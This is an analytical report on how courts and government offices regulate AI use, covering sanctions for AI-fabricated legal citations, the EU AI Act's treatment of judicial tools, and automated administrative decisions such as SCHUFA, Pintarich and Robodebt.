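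The court then used two powers. Rule 38 of the appeal rules lets a court penalize a frivolous appeal without finding bad intent, but only by awarding costs and lawyers' fees. To go further, the judges relied on a court's inherent authority over those who appear before it, which requires bad faith or something close to it. Bush found that any reasonable lawyer would know a case has no merit if its only authority is imaginary. The lawyers' failure to explain themselves also counted against them. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them jointly to pay their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal plus double costs.

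The court never expressly found that the lawyers had used AI. It didn't need to, because a lawyer is responsible for a false citation whether a chatbot, a careless assistant or the lawyer made it up.

Honesty afterwards seems to make a large difference to the penalty. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeal court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for filing a brief drafted largely or wholly by AI without verifying it, and for not being forthcoming when the judges asked about it. In Ohio, a lawyer whose brief cited four invented cases answered a federal court's request for copies with 1,395 pages of other case law, and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her. That court ordered her to pay $7,500, and on 24 November 2026 the state's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reported.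 The suspension was also for neglecting several clients.

Good faith is not a complete defence. The Tenth Circuit penalised a lawyer under Rule 38 for seven cases invented by ChatGPT, although she said she had not meant to mislead anyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*. The court judged her conduct by an objective standard. Sanctions can also harm the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York federal judge who imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his AI use.

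England has reached a similar position without a signature rule of this kind. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the High Court dealt with two cases together. In the first, a housing claim, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, listed the court's powers, which range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. She found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but the court chose not to start them and referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. Sharp also wrote that guidance alone was not enough, and called on the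 heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

### How a judge answers

A judge who has relied on invented material can withdraw the ruling without waiting for an appeal. The losing side could not normally have appealed at once against Neals's refusal to dismiss a case or Wingate's temporary restraining order, so in both cases the correction depended on the losing side's lawyers noticing the errors and raising them with the judge who had made them.

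Grassley pointed out in his speech that both cases involved parties with the money and legal talent to push back. He feared that the truth might never have come out if the same thing had happened to a poor litigant or one without a lawyer. He is probably right, since checking a judge's citations takes time, access to a database and some courage.

A lawyer's error can become a judge's. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), one of several incidents the ABA Journal reported, a Georgia appeal court overturned a trial judge's order in a divorce case because the order relied on fake cases. The appeal court noted that the husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in American state courts. It fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not fine the judge.

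Judicial discipline seldom addresses ordinary mistakes. Under a 1980 law, anyone may complain about a federal judge to the chief judge of the region, who may dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling. A council of judges can reprimand a colleague or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, through impeachment, and the Constitution forbids any cut in a judge's pay. A losing party cannot sue a judge for damages over a judicial act. The lawyers who exposed the false AI citations in New York were awarded nearly $39,000, but the CorMedix lawyers, who did the same in Neals's court, had no comparable claim against the judge.

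A New York bill would narrow this gap for state judges. Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced it in November and plans to press for it in the 2027 session (Queens Daily Eagle, *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, 2026). Judges could still use AI, but issuing an order that cites "fabricated legal authority" would be misconduct. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which can already admonish or remove judges, would decide how much the judge was to blame, whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and what penalty to impose. Hinchey says it would be the first such law in the country.

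### Colombia and Argentina

Courts in two Latin American countries have ruled on a judge's own use of AI, and neither ruling depended on an invented citation. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that a health insurer could not charge fees for an autistic child's therapy. He asked ChatGPT several questions and copied its answers into the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in decision T-323 of 2024 and let the result stand. It found that the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot, so he had not delegated the decision to it. But the court warned judges against unverified use and ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which led to the disclosure duty that Colombian judges now have.

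In Argentina, an appeal court in the province of Chubut annulled a robbery conviction in October 2025. The trial judge's written judgment still contained a line from a chatbot offering a section ready to "copy and paste". The appeal judges could not tell how much of the reasoning was his. They ordered a new trial before a different judge and sent the matter to the province's highest court, which handles discipline.

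The two courts asked a similar question, whether the judge had made the decision rather than the chatbot, and the evidence pointed to opposite answers. The Colombian test is hard to apply because it depends on whether the judge reached a decision before consulting the chatbot, which usually only the judge knows. The Argentine judge was caught because he forgot to delete a line, and a judge who relied on the chatbot just as much but deleted that line would not have been.

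The American judges, Neals and Wingate, withdrew their rulings because of false material in them. But the Argentine court would presumably have annulled the conviction even if everything in the ruling had been accurate, because the defendant was entitled to a judge's reasons.

### How many judges use AI

The best figures for federal judges come from the Northwestern survey. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738 in December 2025. Most of the 112 respondents used at least one AI tool. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5 percent. Of the 110 judges who answered the question on uses, only two said they drafted court documents such as orders with AI. Five said they used it to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make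 decisions, which the interim guidance cautions against. The survey did not establish what those two meant by this.

Some of these figures are probably too low. Fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, and they did so weeks after two colleagues had made headlines for AI errors. Fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after naming an AI tool they used, and three of them used it every week. Perhaps judges don't think of the AI inside a familiar legal database as AI. In his letter, Neals similarly distinguished drafting with generative AI from using research tools whose built-in AI a user cannot avoid.

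Judges reported more AI research by others in their chambers than by themselves, and some said they did not know whether their clerks used AI. About 20 percent formally prohibited AI in chambers, a third permitted it, and 24 percent had no official policy. One judge's clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the AI cited were fake.

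Surveys of state courts are harder to interpret. In spring 2025, 17 percent of 443 judges and court staff said their court used generative AI, according to LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025). In the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), about half of the judges and law clerks said they personally used AI for legal research. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that AI use tripled in a year. The 2026 survey also had only 116 respondents across all court jobs, and Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers and courts.

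The 2026 survey answers suggest that individuals have adopted AI faster than their courts. Most respondents already used AI in some way, mainly public tools such as ChatGPT, while just over a tenth said their court had built AI into its work. One judge had lost a clerk to funding cuts and now used AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare them with case law. Strict limits on which tasks AI may be used for would burden that judge more than a federal judge with several clerks.

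### Does judicial independence justify the difference?

Lawyers face harsher penalties than judges for relying on false AI output. Judges face stricter limits on the tasks they may use AI for in New South Wales and in some American chambers, but in the US federal courts as a whole these limits are only advice. Strict limits in advance could make up for light penalties afterwards, provided the limits are binding. If nobody can fine a judge for citing an invented case, there is more reason to keep judges away from tools that invent cases. At present, many American judges face neither a binding limit nor a likely penalty.

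Judicial independence is a good reason not to fine judges for wrong decisions. Every case has a loser with a motive to complain, and a legislature with the power to punish errors could use it against rulings it disliked. Grassley ended his speech by warning that Congress would step in if the courts did not fix the problem. Even someone who agrees with him about AI might hesitate to give a Senate committee power over how judges write opinions.

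The argument that discipline puts pressure on judges' views is much weaker for invented citations, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists without deciding whether the judge ruled correctly. Hinchey's bill mostly limits discipline to that question, but it also requires the commission to ask whether the fabrication changed the outcome. The commission would then have to work out how the case should have gone, which is normally a question for an appeal court. It would be better to ask only whether the judge took reasonable steps to check, which would also protect a judge deceived by a lawyer's draft.

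Judicial independence doesn't justify secrecy about the cause of an error either. Neals and Wingate could have told the parties in July what they told the Senate in October without giving anyone influence over their decisions. Independence also doesn't justify leaving lawyers unpaid for the hours they spend exposing a judge's false citations, because a court system could repay them from its own budget without charging the judge.

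## The EU AI Act: the same legal tool in a judge's hands and a lawyer's

Australian and American courts write their AI rules for the people who use the tools. The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates the companies that supply the tools, and it imposes more duties on a company for a product meant for judges than for the same product meant for lawyers.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, leaves many others alone, and imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems. The fullest account of these systems is in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published for comment on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure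 Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

### How the Act classifies a system

Classification starts with a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops or sells the system, and it must classify the system before putting it on the market.

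General chatbots are a problem for this approach because judges can use them as easily as anyone else. Carnat, in an article on generative AI in the administration of justice, notes that generative systems can perform a wider variety of tasks than older rule-based systems, and with greater autonomy. The Commission puts the burden on the provider, so a system presented as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the company consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes it. Read literally, this would make many general chatbots high-risk unless their makers clearly rule out use by judges.

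The European Commission warns that a court that gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties. It is less clear whether a single judge who pastes a case file into a chatbot has changed the chatbot's purpose in this sense. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that part of the Act.

The provider next compares the intended purpose with Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include education, policing and border control. Point 8(a) covers systems meant for a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to help the authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar uses in out-of-court dispute resolution. Although the text joins the two kinds of help with "and", the Commission considers either one enough for a system to be covered.

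*Recital 61* of the Act's preamble gives the reasons, naming bias, error and opacity as the risks and adding that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The first reason concerns error and the second concerns the authority to decide. But a recital guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself, and neither point 8(a) nor the classification rules prohibits a court from delegating a decision to a machine. That prohibition would have to come from national constitutions and the right to a fair trial.

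A system on the list can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it does not materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four ways to qualify. The system may be meant only to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
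- prepare for an assessment.

These exceptions do not apply to systems that profile people, for example by predicting their behaviour from personal data. Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but the EU's lawmakers refused, according to the law firm Cooley.

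In the European Commission's reading, a company cannot make a high-risk system low-risk by requiring a judge to approve its output, because human involvement cannot change the system's purpose. That seems right, given automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output. The Act makes human oversight one of the duties that come with high-risk status.

### What high-risk status requires, and from when

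The other duties resemble a manufacturer's. A provider must manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and make sure the system is accurate and secure, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* explains. Public bodies that use high-risk systems also have duties, including assessing the effect on fundamental rights, according to Marchetti (2026) in *European Union*.

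The AI Act allows a judge to use a high-risk tool if the provider and the court meet their duties. The Commission's examples of high-risk products include one that analyses a case and drafts the whole judgment, and the Act would allow even this on the same conditions, though other laws might still forbid it. The New South Wales guidelines limit the tasks for which a judge may use AI, whereas the AI Act limits the tools and has almost no rules on which parts of the job a judge may use them for.

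None of these duties applies to legal tools yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers can follow to show they comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

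Products already on the market in December 2027 come under the rules only if their providers later change the design significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. Public authorities presumably include courts but not private arbitration centres, so an unchanged product could stay outside the rules indefinitely if its provider sells it only to arbitrators.

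### "Judicial authority" and "on their behalf"

The Act does not define "judicial authority". In paragraphs 409 to 413 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission applies the term mainly to courts and judges. It borrows the Court of Justice's description of an independent body, established by law, that can make binding decisions in the administration of justice. Public prosecutors usually fall under the Act's separate rules on law enforcement. The term does not cover offices that manage courts without deciding cases.

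Paragraph 411 also leaves out competition and data protection authorities acting as administrative bodies. This exclusion is harder to explain, because their decisions bind companies. The Commission points out that courts can review those decisions, and that point 8(a) may apply at that stage. But an appeal court can also review a trial judge's decision, and the trial judge's tools are still high-risk.

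Paragraphs 414 to 416 cover people who act on a court's behalf. If a court commissions someone to analyse case material, an AI system meant for that analysis is treated like the court's own. A court-appointed expert may fall under the same rule when the court gives the task, instructs the expert and controls the procedure. An expert hired by one party does not, even if the judge relies heavily on the expert's report.

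Lawyers are outside point 8(a) for the same reason. The Commission says that parties and their representatives do not act on behalf of a judicial authority, so a system that helps attorneys prepare documents for a court is not covered. It says the phrase "on behalf of" is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules by selling to a contractor when the risk is the same as if the authority used the system itself. The Commission doesn't ask whether a lawyer's tool could create a similar risk in another way.

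### One product for a judge, an arbitrator, a mediator and a lawyer

A product that reads a case file, picks out precedents and suggests how they apply closely matches an example in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. The document classifies the example as high-risk when it is meant for judges. None of the exceptions applies, because the suggestions influence the decision.

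An arbitrator is a private person whom the parties choose to decide their dispute. The award generally binds them, and courts will enforce it much as they enforce a judgment, so the product is high-risk for an arbitrator too. A service in which an AI system drafts the award itself would also be high-risk. A mediator helps the parties reach their own agreement, which they are free to refuse. The product is not high-risk if the provider intends it for mediation, even though the mediator may read the same file and receive the same suggestions.

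| Intended user | Does the outcome bind the parties? | High-risk under point 8(a)? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst commissioned by a court | The court's judgment does | Yes |
| Arbitrator | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer complaints body whose decisions bind only the trader | Yes, one of them | Yes |
| Mediator | Only if they agree | No |
| Lawyer, or an expert hired by one party | No | No |
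| Competition authority | Yes, subject to review by a court | No |

For people who resolve disputes, whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on whether their decisions are binding, not on the amount at stake. The Commission treats systems that draft small-claims decisions as high-risk, as well as systems that draft payment orders for undisputed debts. If the risk of error in each case were the only concern, undisputed debts would be an obvious candidate for lighter rules, although a fault in such a system could recur across thousands of orders.

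The test is less clear when a procedure can end in more than one way. Under EU law, the parties to a mediation can ask for their agreement to be made enforceable, which gives it the same effect as a judgment. Some consumer bodies propose a solution in one case and impose one in another, depending on the parties' wishes. The provider must classify the product before it is used in any of these procedures. The Commission recommends checking national law case by case, but a company selling to mediators in many countries would probably find it easier to treat the product as high-risk everywhere.

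Consumers also have a protection that doesn't depend on whether a tool is classified as high-risk. Under 2025 amendments to the EU directive on consumer dispute resolution, a body that uses automated means to decide whether to take a case, or how to resolve it, must tell the parties that it does so, and they have a right to request human review of the outcome. The rule covers automated systems too simple to count as AI. It applies alongside the AI Act, and data protection law has its own provisions on automated decisions. The Commission mentions no exception for outcomes that the parties may refuse, so a consumer might have a right to human review even when the body's tool is not high-risk.

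Unlike high-risk status, this right can help the person who lost get their case looked at again. The technical documentation and logs required for high-risk systems help a regulator find out whether a product is sound.

### Finding the law and interpreting it

Judges can use some AI research tools without triggering the high-risk rules, because the Commission separates retrieving information from interpreting it. A program that organises documents or finds statutes and cases by keyword is a search tool. It becomes an aid to interpretation when it assigns meaning to a source, resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion. Suggesting precedents based on the facts of a case also counts as interpretation.

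This line is very close to ordinary searching. A judge who types "family maintenance" is retrieving cases. If she instead describes a father who moved abroad and stopped paying, and asks for similar cases, the program has to determine which earlier facts resemble hers. The Commission would exempt a public case-law database that accepts questions in everyday language and summarises the results, because it performs only narrow procedural tasks. But the Commission also lists identifying the relevant legal aspects of a text and summarising it as an example of interpretation, so a provider could reasonably be unsure which description fits its product.

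The Commission places a tool that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence outside point 8(a), because it organises facts without evaluating them. That is true in a contract dispute where every email has a date. But if two witnesses put the same phone call on different days, a tool that lists only one date has chosen between their accounts. A tool that lists both dates and flags the conflict would fit the Commission's description better.

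### Checking a draft and suggesting a result

A tool that suggests how precedents apply is high-risk, but some tools a judge uses after writing a draft are not. Proofreading tools are exempt if the Act covers them at all. The Commission also exempts a tool that compares a draft judgment with the case file and flags factual questions the judge has not addressed, as long as it does not suggest answers or assess whether a witness is credible. Both kinds of tool count as improving work a person has completed.

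Drafting before consulting AI matters because a judge who has already formed a view can more easily reject a bad suggestion than one who starts from the AI's answer. Colombia's Constitutional Court used a similar test in its ChatGPT ruling. But in the EU, a tool's risk class depends on how its provider describes it, so a judge could easily get around this order by writing three lines, calling them a draft, and asking a low-risk tool what is missing.

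The Commission says that an improvement under this exemption must not lead to a materially different result or change anyone's legal position. But a judge who learns that she has overlooked a witness may well change her mind, and she should. A check that could never affect the outcome would be of little use. The better reading is probably that a judge may use the tool to raise a question but not to answer it, which is the distinction the Commission's own example draws.

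### When both lawyers use the same tool

Suppose the lawyers on both sides of a case use the product that picks precedents, and it misses the same important judgment for each. The judge uses no AI and reads two briefs that omit the judgment. If she doesn't find it herself, the product has influenced the outcome about as much as if she had used it, but the high-risk rules never applied.

The other side normally guards against a lawyer's omissions, since it has every reason to look for the case that the first lawyer left out. This safeguard weakens when both sides rely on the same AI supplier, or when one side has no lawyer. An error that the other side misses can end up in the judge's order, as in the Georgia divorce case. The Commission assesses the combined influence of connected modules in a single product, so that companies cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system up. It has no equivalent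 for separate copies of a product used by opposing sides in court.

There are still reasons to worry more about the judge's tool. A judge knows that a brief is one-sided and reads it with that in mind, but she has no opponent to warn her about her own research tool. A court may also use one tool for all its cases, while lawyers can choose among many. These reasons justify treating the two differently in the usual case, though they are much weaker if a few companies come to supply most lawyers' tools.

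Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help a court with its reasoning. The Commission seems to accept that influence alone is not enough, since it excludes speech-to-text systems while conceding that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights.

A company that wants to sell one product to both judges and lawyers must in practice either meet the high-risk duties or clearly exclude judges in everything it publishes about the product. Excluding judges will often be cheaper, since a country has far more lawyers than judges. Courts could end up with fewer tools than the lawyers who appear before them, even though no legislature decided that they should.

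## Government offices: automated decisions on tax, benefits and patents

Government offices make far more binding decisions than courts do, and they began automating some of them decades before chatbots existed. Courts set one group of AI limits for judges and another for lawyers. Administrative law, which governs how public offices use their powers, limits the office but places almost no limits on people who apply for a pension or a permit. The limits on the office often depend on whether the official has discretion.

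### Germany: no machine where the official has a choice

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An official has discretion if the law lets her close a noisy bar, shorten its hours or leave it alone. She has a margin of assessment if courts will not review in detail how she applies a standard, such as the quality of an exam answer.

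A reform of tax procedure introduced the section, which has applied since 1 January 2017, according to the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling. The section does not by itself permit any office to automate decisions. *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, one law that does, lets Germany's public broadcasters send fee notices with no human involved, again only where they have no discretion or margin of assessment. The fee is a flat sum per household, so a notice usually requires no judgment.

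If the law allows only one correct answer, a program that applies the rule properly gives the same answer as an official, so the office hasn't delegated any judgment. But when the law allows several answers, the legislature gave the choice among them to the office. This reason for restricting automation rests on authority, so it would apply even to a program that made no mistakes. Germany doesn't follow it everywhere. Its separate codes for taxes and social benefits let a computer decide unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

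The discretion test also does little to catch factual errors. A rule may leave no choice and still produce a wrong result because the program has the wrong income or address. The state parliament of Baden-Württemberg addressed this problem when it adopted its own section 35a (Landtag Baden-Württemberg, 2021). It required authorities that automate their decisions to take account of important facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. The federal act also contains this duty.

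### Canada: the human decides when the stakes are high

Canada's federal government sorts automated decisions by how much harm they could do. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it produces an automated system. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with little or no effect on people's rights, health or finances, where any effect is brief and reversible. Level IV covers decisions with very serious, irreversible effects. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

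The Canadian and German tests can lead to opposite results. Under the German test, an office could not let a machine choose between two harmless options, but it could let one apply a strict rule that causes a family to lose its home, if a law permitted that. Canada would let a machine make the first decision but require a person for the second. The Canadian questionnaire includes a question on whether a system replaces decisions that need judgment or discretion, but it is only one of many.

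The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is a weakness in the questionnaire, because not knowing the answer to a question about risk can lower the impact level and with it the amount of human involvement.

Canada's rules cover more systems than Germany's. Section 35a applies only to fully automated decisions, so an office can avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

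### SCHUFA: when a score becomes the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to public offices and private companies alike. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article, which does not mention discretion, makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

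Organisations could try to get around the word "solely" by having one calculate and another decide. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score estimating how likely a person is to repay a loan. A person the judgment calls OQ was refused credit based on such a score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind it and to erase the data, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the EU's Court of Justice, or CJEU, whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

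In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score produced by SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court had two arguments, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The first was factual, since the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The second was that people would otherwise lose protection. The GDPR entitles a person to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the duty to explain it would fall on the bank, which couldn't explain the score, and not on SCHUFA, which could.

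The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if no one invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. An agency whose scores count as decisions must therefore qualify for one of the exceptions.

SCHUFA was an adviser that took no side and could not bind anyone, but the court treated its advice as the decision because of how the banks used it. An agency does not control its customers, so the same score could be a decision at a bank that always follows it and only advice at a bank that interviews every applicant. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a product's class depends on the purpose its provider declares before selling it. The SCHUFA test is harder for a supplier to apply, but also harder to get around by careful labelling.

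It should matter to government offices as well. A benefits office that buys fraud scores from a contractor and stops payments whenever the score is high uses scores the same way the banks do, and having an employee stop the payments by hand would not obviously help.

### The United Kingdom loosens its version

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it in 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation must tell people about automated decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. According to Mondaq's *UK data reform becomes reality*, the older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use special category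 data, such as health or ethnicity. Decisions on disability benefits will often fall under it because they depend on medical records.

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Approving every result without reading it should not count as meaningful involvement, but how much reading is enough remains unclear. The UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on guidance in March 2026.

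The change mostly affects who has to act first. Under the EU rule, the organisation must find an exception before it automates. In Britain it may usually go ahead, and the person affected has to notice a bad decision and object. This weakens protection for people who don't read official letters closely or are afraid of the office that sends them.

### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

An Australian tax dispute brought to court the question of whether a computer had made a decision. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.1 million Australian dollars, including at least 300,000 in interest charges, and asked the office to cancel the interest. On 8 December 2014 an official sent him a computer-generated letter offering to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest. The official had used a template for bulk letters and could change neither the text nor the interest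 calculation, according to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*. The letter was unsigned but carried the Deputy Commissioner's printed name, according to *‘It is a bad look’*.

Pintarich took the letter as a settlement. In May 2016 the office decided not to cancel the outstanding interest. He argued in court that the office had already used its discretion by sending the letter, and so could not decide otherwise. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the first judge disagreed because neither the letter nor the circumstances around it showed that an authorised officer had deliberated on the request.

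In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia held that no decision had been made. In their view, a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion, and this case had only the outward sign. Justice Kerr dissented and warned that automation was overtaking the expectation that a human mental process lies behind every official decision. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal that October (The Tax Institute, 2018).

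People usually ask for a human decider to protect citizens from automated decisions, but here the requirement protected the tax office from being bound by its own letter. Pintarich could not have known whether an official had thought about his case. Kerr seems right that an office that sends such letters should bear the risk, at least when the reader has good reason to believe them. A software error could then give away millions in public money, but the office, unlike the taxpayer, can test its templates before sending them.

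Parliament can avoid the problem by stating in a statute that a computer may decide. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells Australian departments that they need express legislative authority whenever a system itself makes an administrative decision under legislation. It also warns that Senate committees will check whether any of the automated decisions are discretionary or evaluative, and whether the system could "fetter" a discretion by applying fixed criteria where the law requires a decision on the merits of each case. Australia's position is thus close to Germany's, but it relies on parliamentary scrutiny rather than a general ban.

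### Robodebt

Robodebt was the name Australians gave to a scheme, introduced about ten years ago, that demanded money back from people who had received welfare payments. It automated simple arithmetic and used no model trained on data, so it was not AI.

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight (two weeks), but the tax office holds figures for the whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and conclude that she owed money. She would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

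Averaging income is accurate only for people whose income never changes, and people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to have a steady income. Under the old procedure, staff looked into mismatches before the department claimed a debt. The scheme removed that check and multiplied the number of claims.

Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) puts the number of people wrongly assessed as owing money at 450,000 or more. Santow and Sacher (2026) write that the scheme affected half a million people, eventually cost taxpayers about $2 billion, and contributed to self-harm in some cases. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful. The Prime Minister called it "a gross betrayal and a human tragedy".

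A ban on automating discretion would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because calculating a debt from fortnightly earnings involves no discretion. The scheme failed because it estimated the income in each fortnight, when the law required the actual figure. A duty like Germany's to consider facts that the automatic procedure misses would have come closer to addressing this fault, though it would still have depended on people knowing that they could object and having kept their payslips. The Canadian test might have done more, since a large wrongful debt is a serious harm for somebody on benefits, but only if the department had answered the questionnaire honestly.

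Human decision-makers were responsible for Robodebt because they chose its method and kept using it. A later rule requiring a person to approve each debt would have helped only if that person had the payslips and the time to read them.

### Reform in Australia since 2023

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The commission also found that some officials had tried to mislead the office of the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The government then introduced a bill obliging public servants to assist the Ombudsman (iTnews, *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*).

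The general framework still does not exist. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), that August. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government made the Attorney-General responsible for developing a framework in July 2026. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that it would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. The government is unlikely to support it.

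Another bill would instead allow automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, and Sacher criticised it in June 2026 for providing few safeguards. FeedBagel's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* quotes a clause that expressly allows automation where the decision involves discretion, an evaluative judgment or the forming of a state of mind. The clause would permit almost exactly what section 35a rules out, and it would also answer the objection in *Pintarich* by removing the need for a mental process.

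### One patent office, different rules for each side

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has rules for both advocates and deciders. An inventor usually applies through a patent attorney or agent. An examiner at the office searches earlier publications, known as prior art, and decides whether the invention is new enough to deserve a patent. If the examiner rejects the application, the attorney can reply with arguments or changes.

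Attorneys may use AI for nearly all of this work. The USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools* (2024) states that nothing prohibits them from drafting documents with it, including patent claims and replies to the examiner. They need not disclose this unless the office asks or the use bears on whether the invention is patentable. Whoever presents a document must review it and vouch for it, much as Rule 11 requires in the federal courts, and simply trusting an AI tool is not enough. Penalties range from striking the document to ending the proceedings.

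In August 2026 the USPTO publicly reprimanded a California patent attorney over a chart containing citations invented by generative AI. Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*, notes that the false citations were to the patent's own record, not to case law. Checking them would have required only the patent's file.

The 2024 guidance told attorneys to disclose when a human had not contributed significantly to a claimed invention, but this instruction lost much of its force in November 2025, when the office withdrew the separate policy it relied on. An inventor must still be human under a 2022 federal appeals court ruling. But examiners now treat AI as a tool like laboratory equipment and question who invented something only if the application names an AI system as an inventor, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026).

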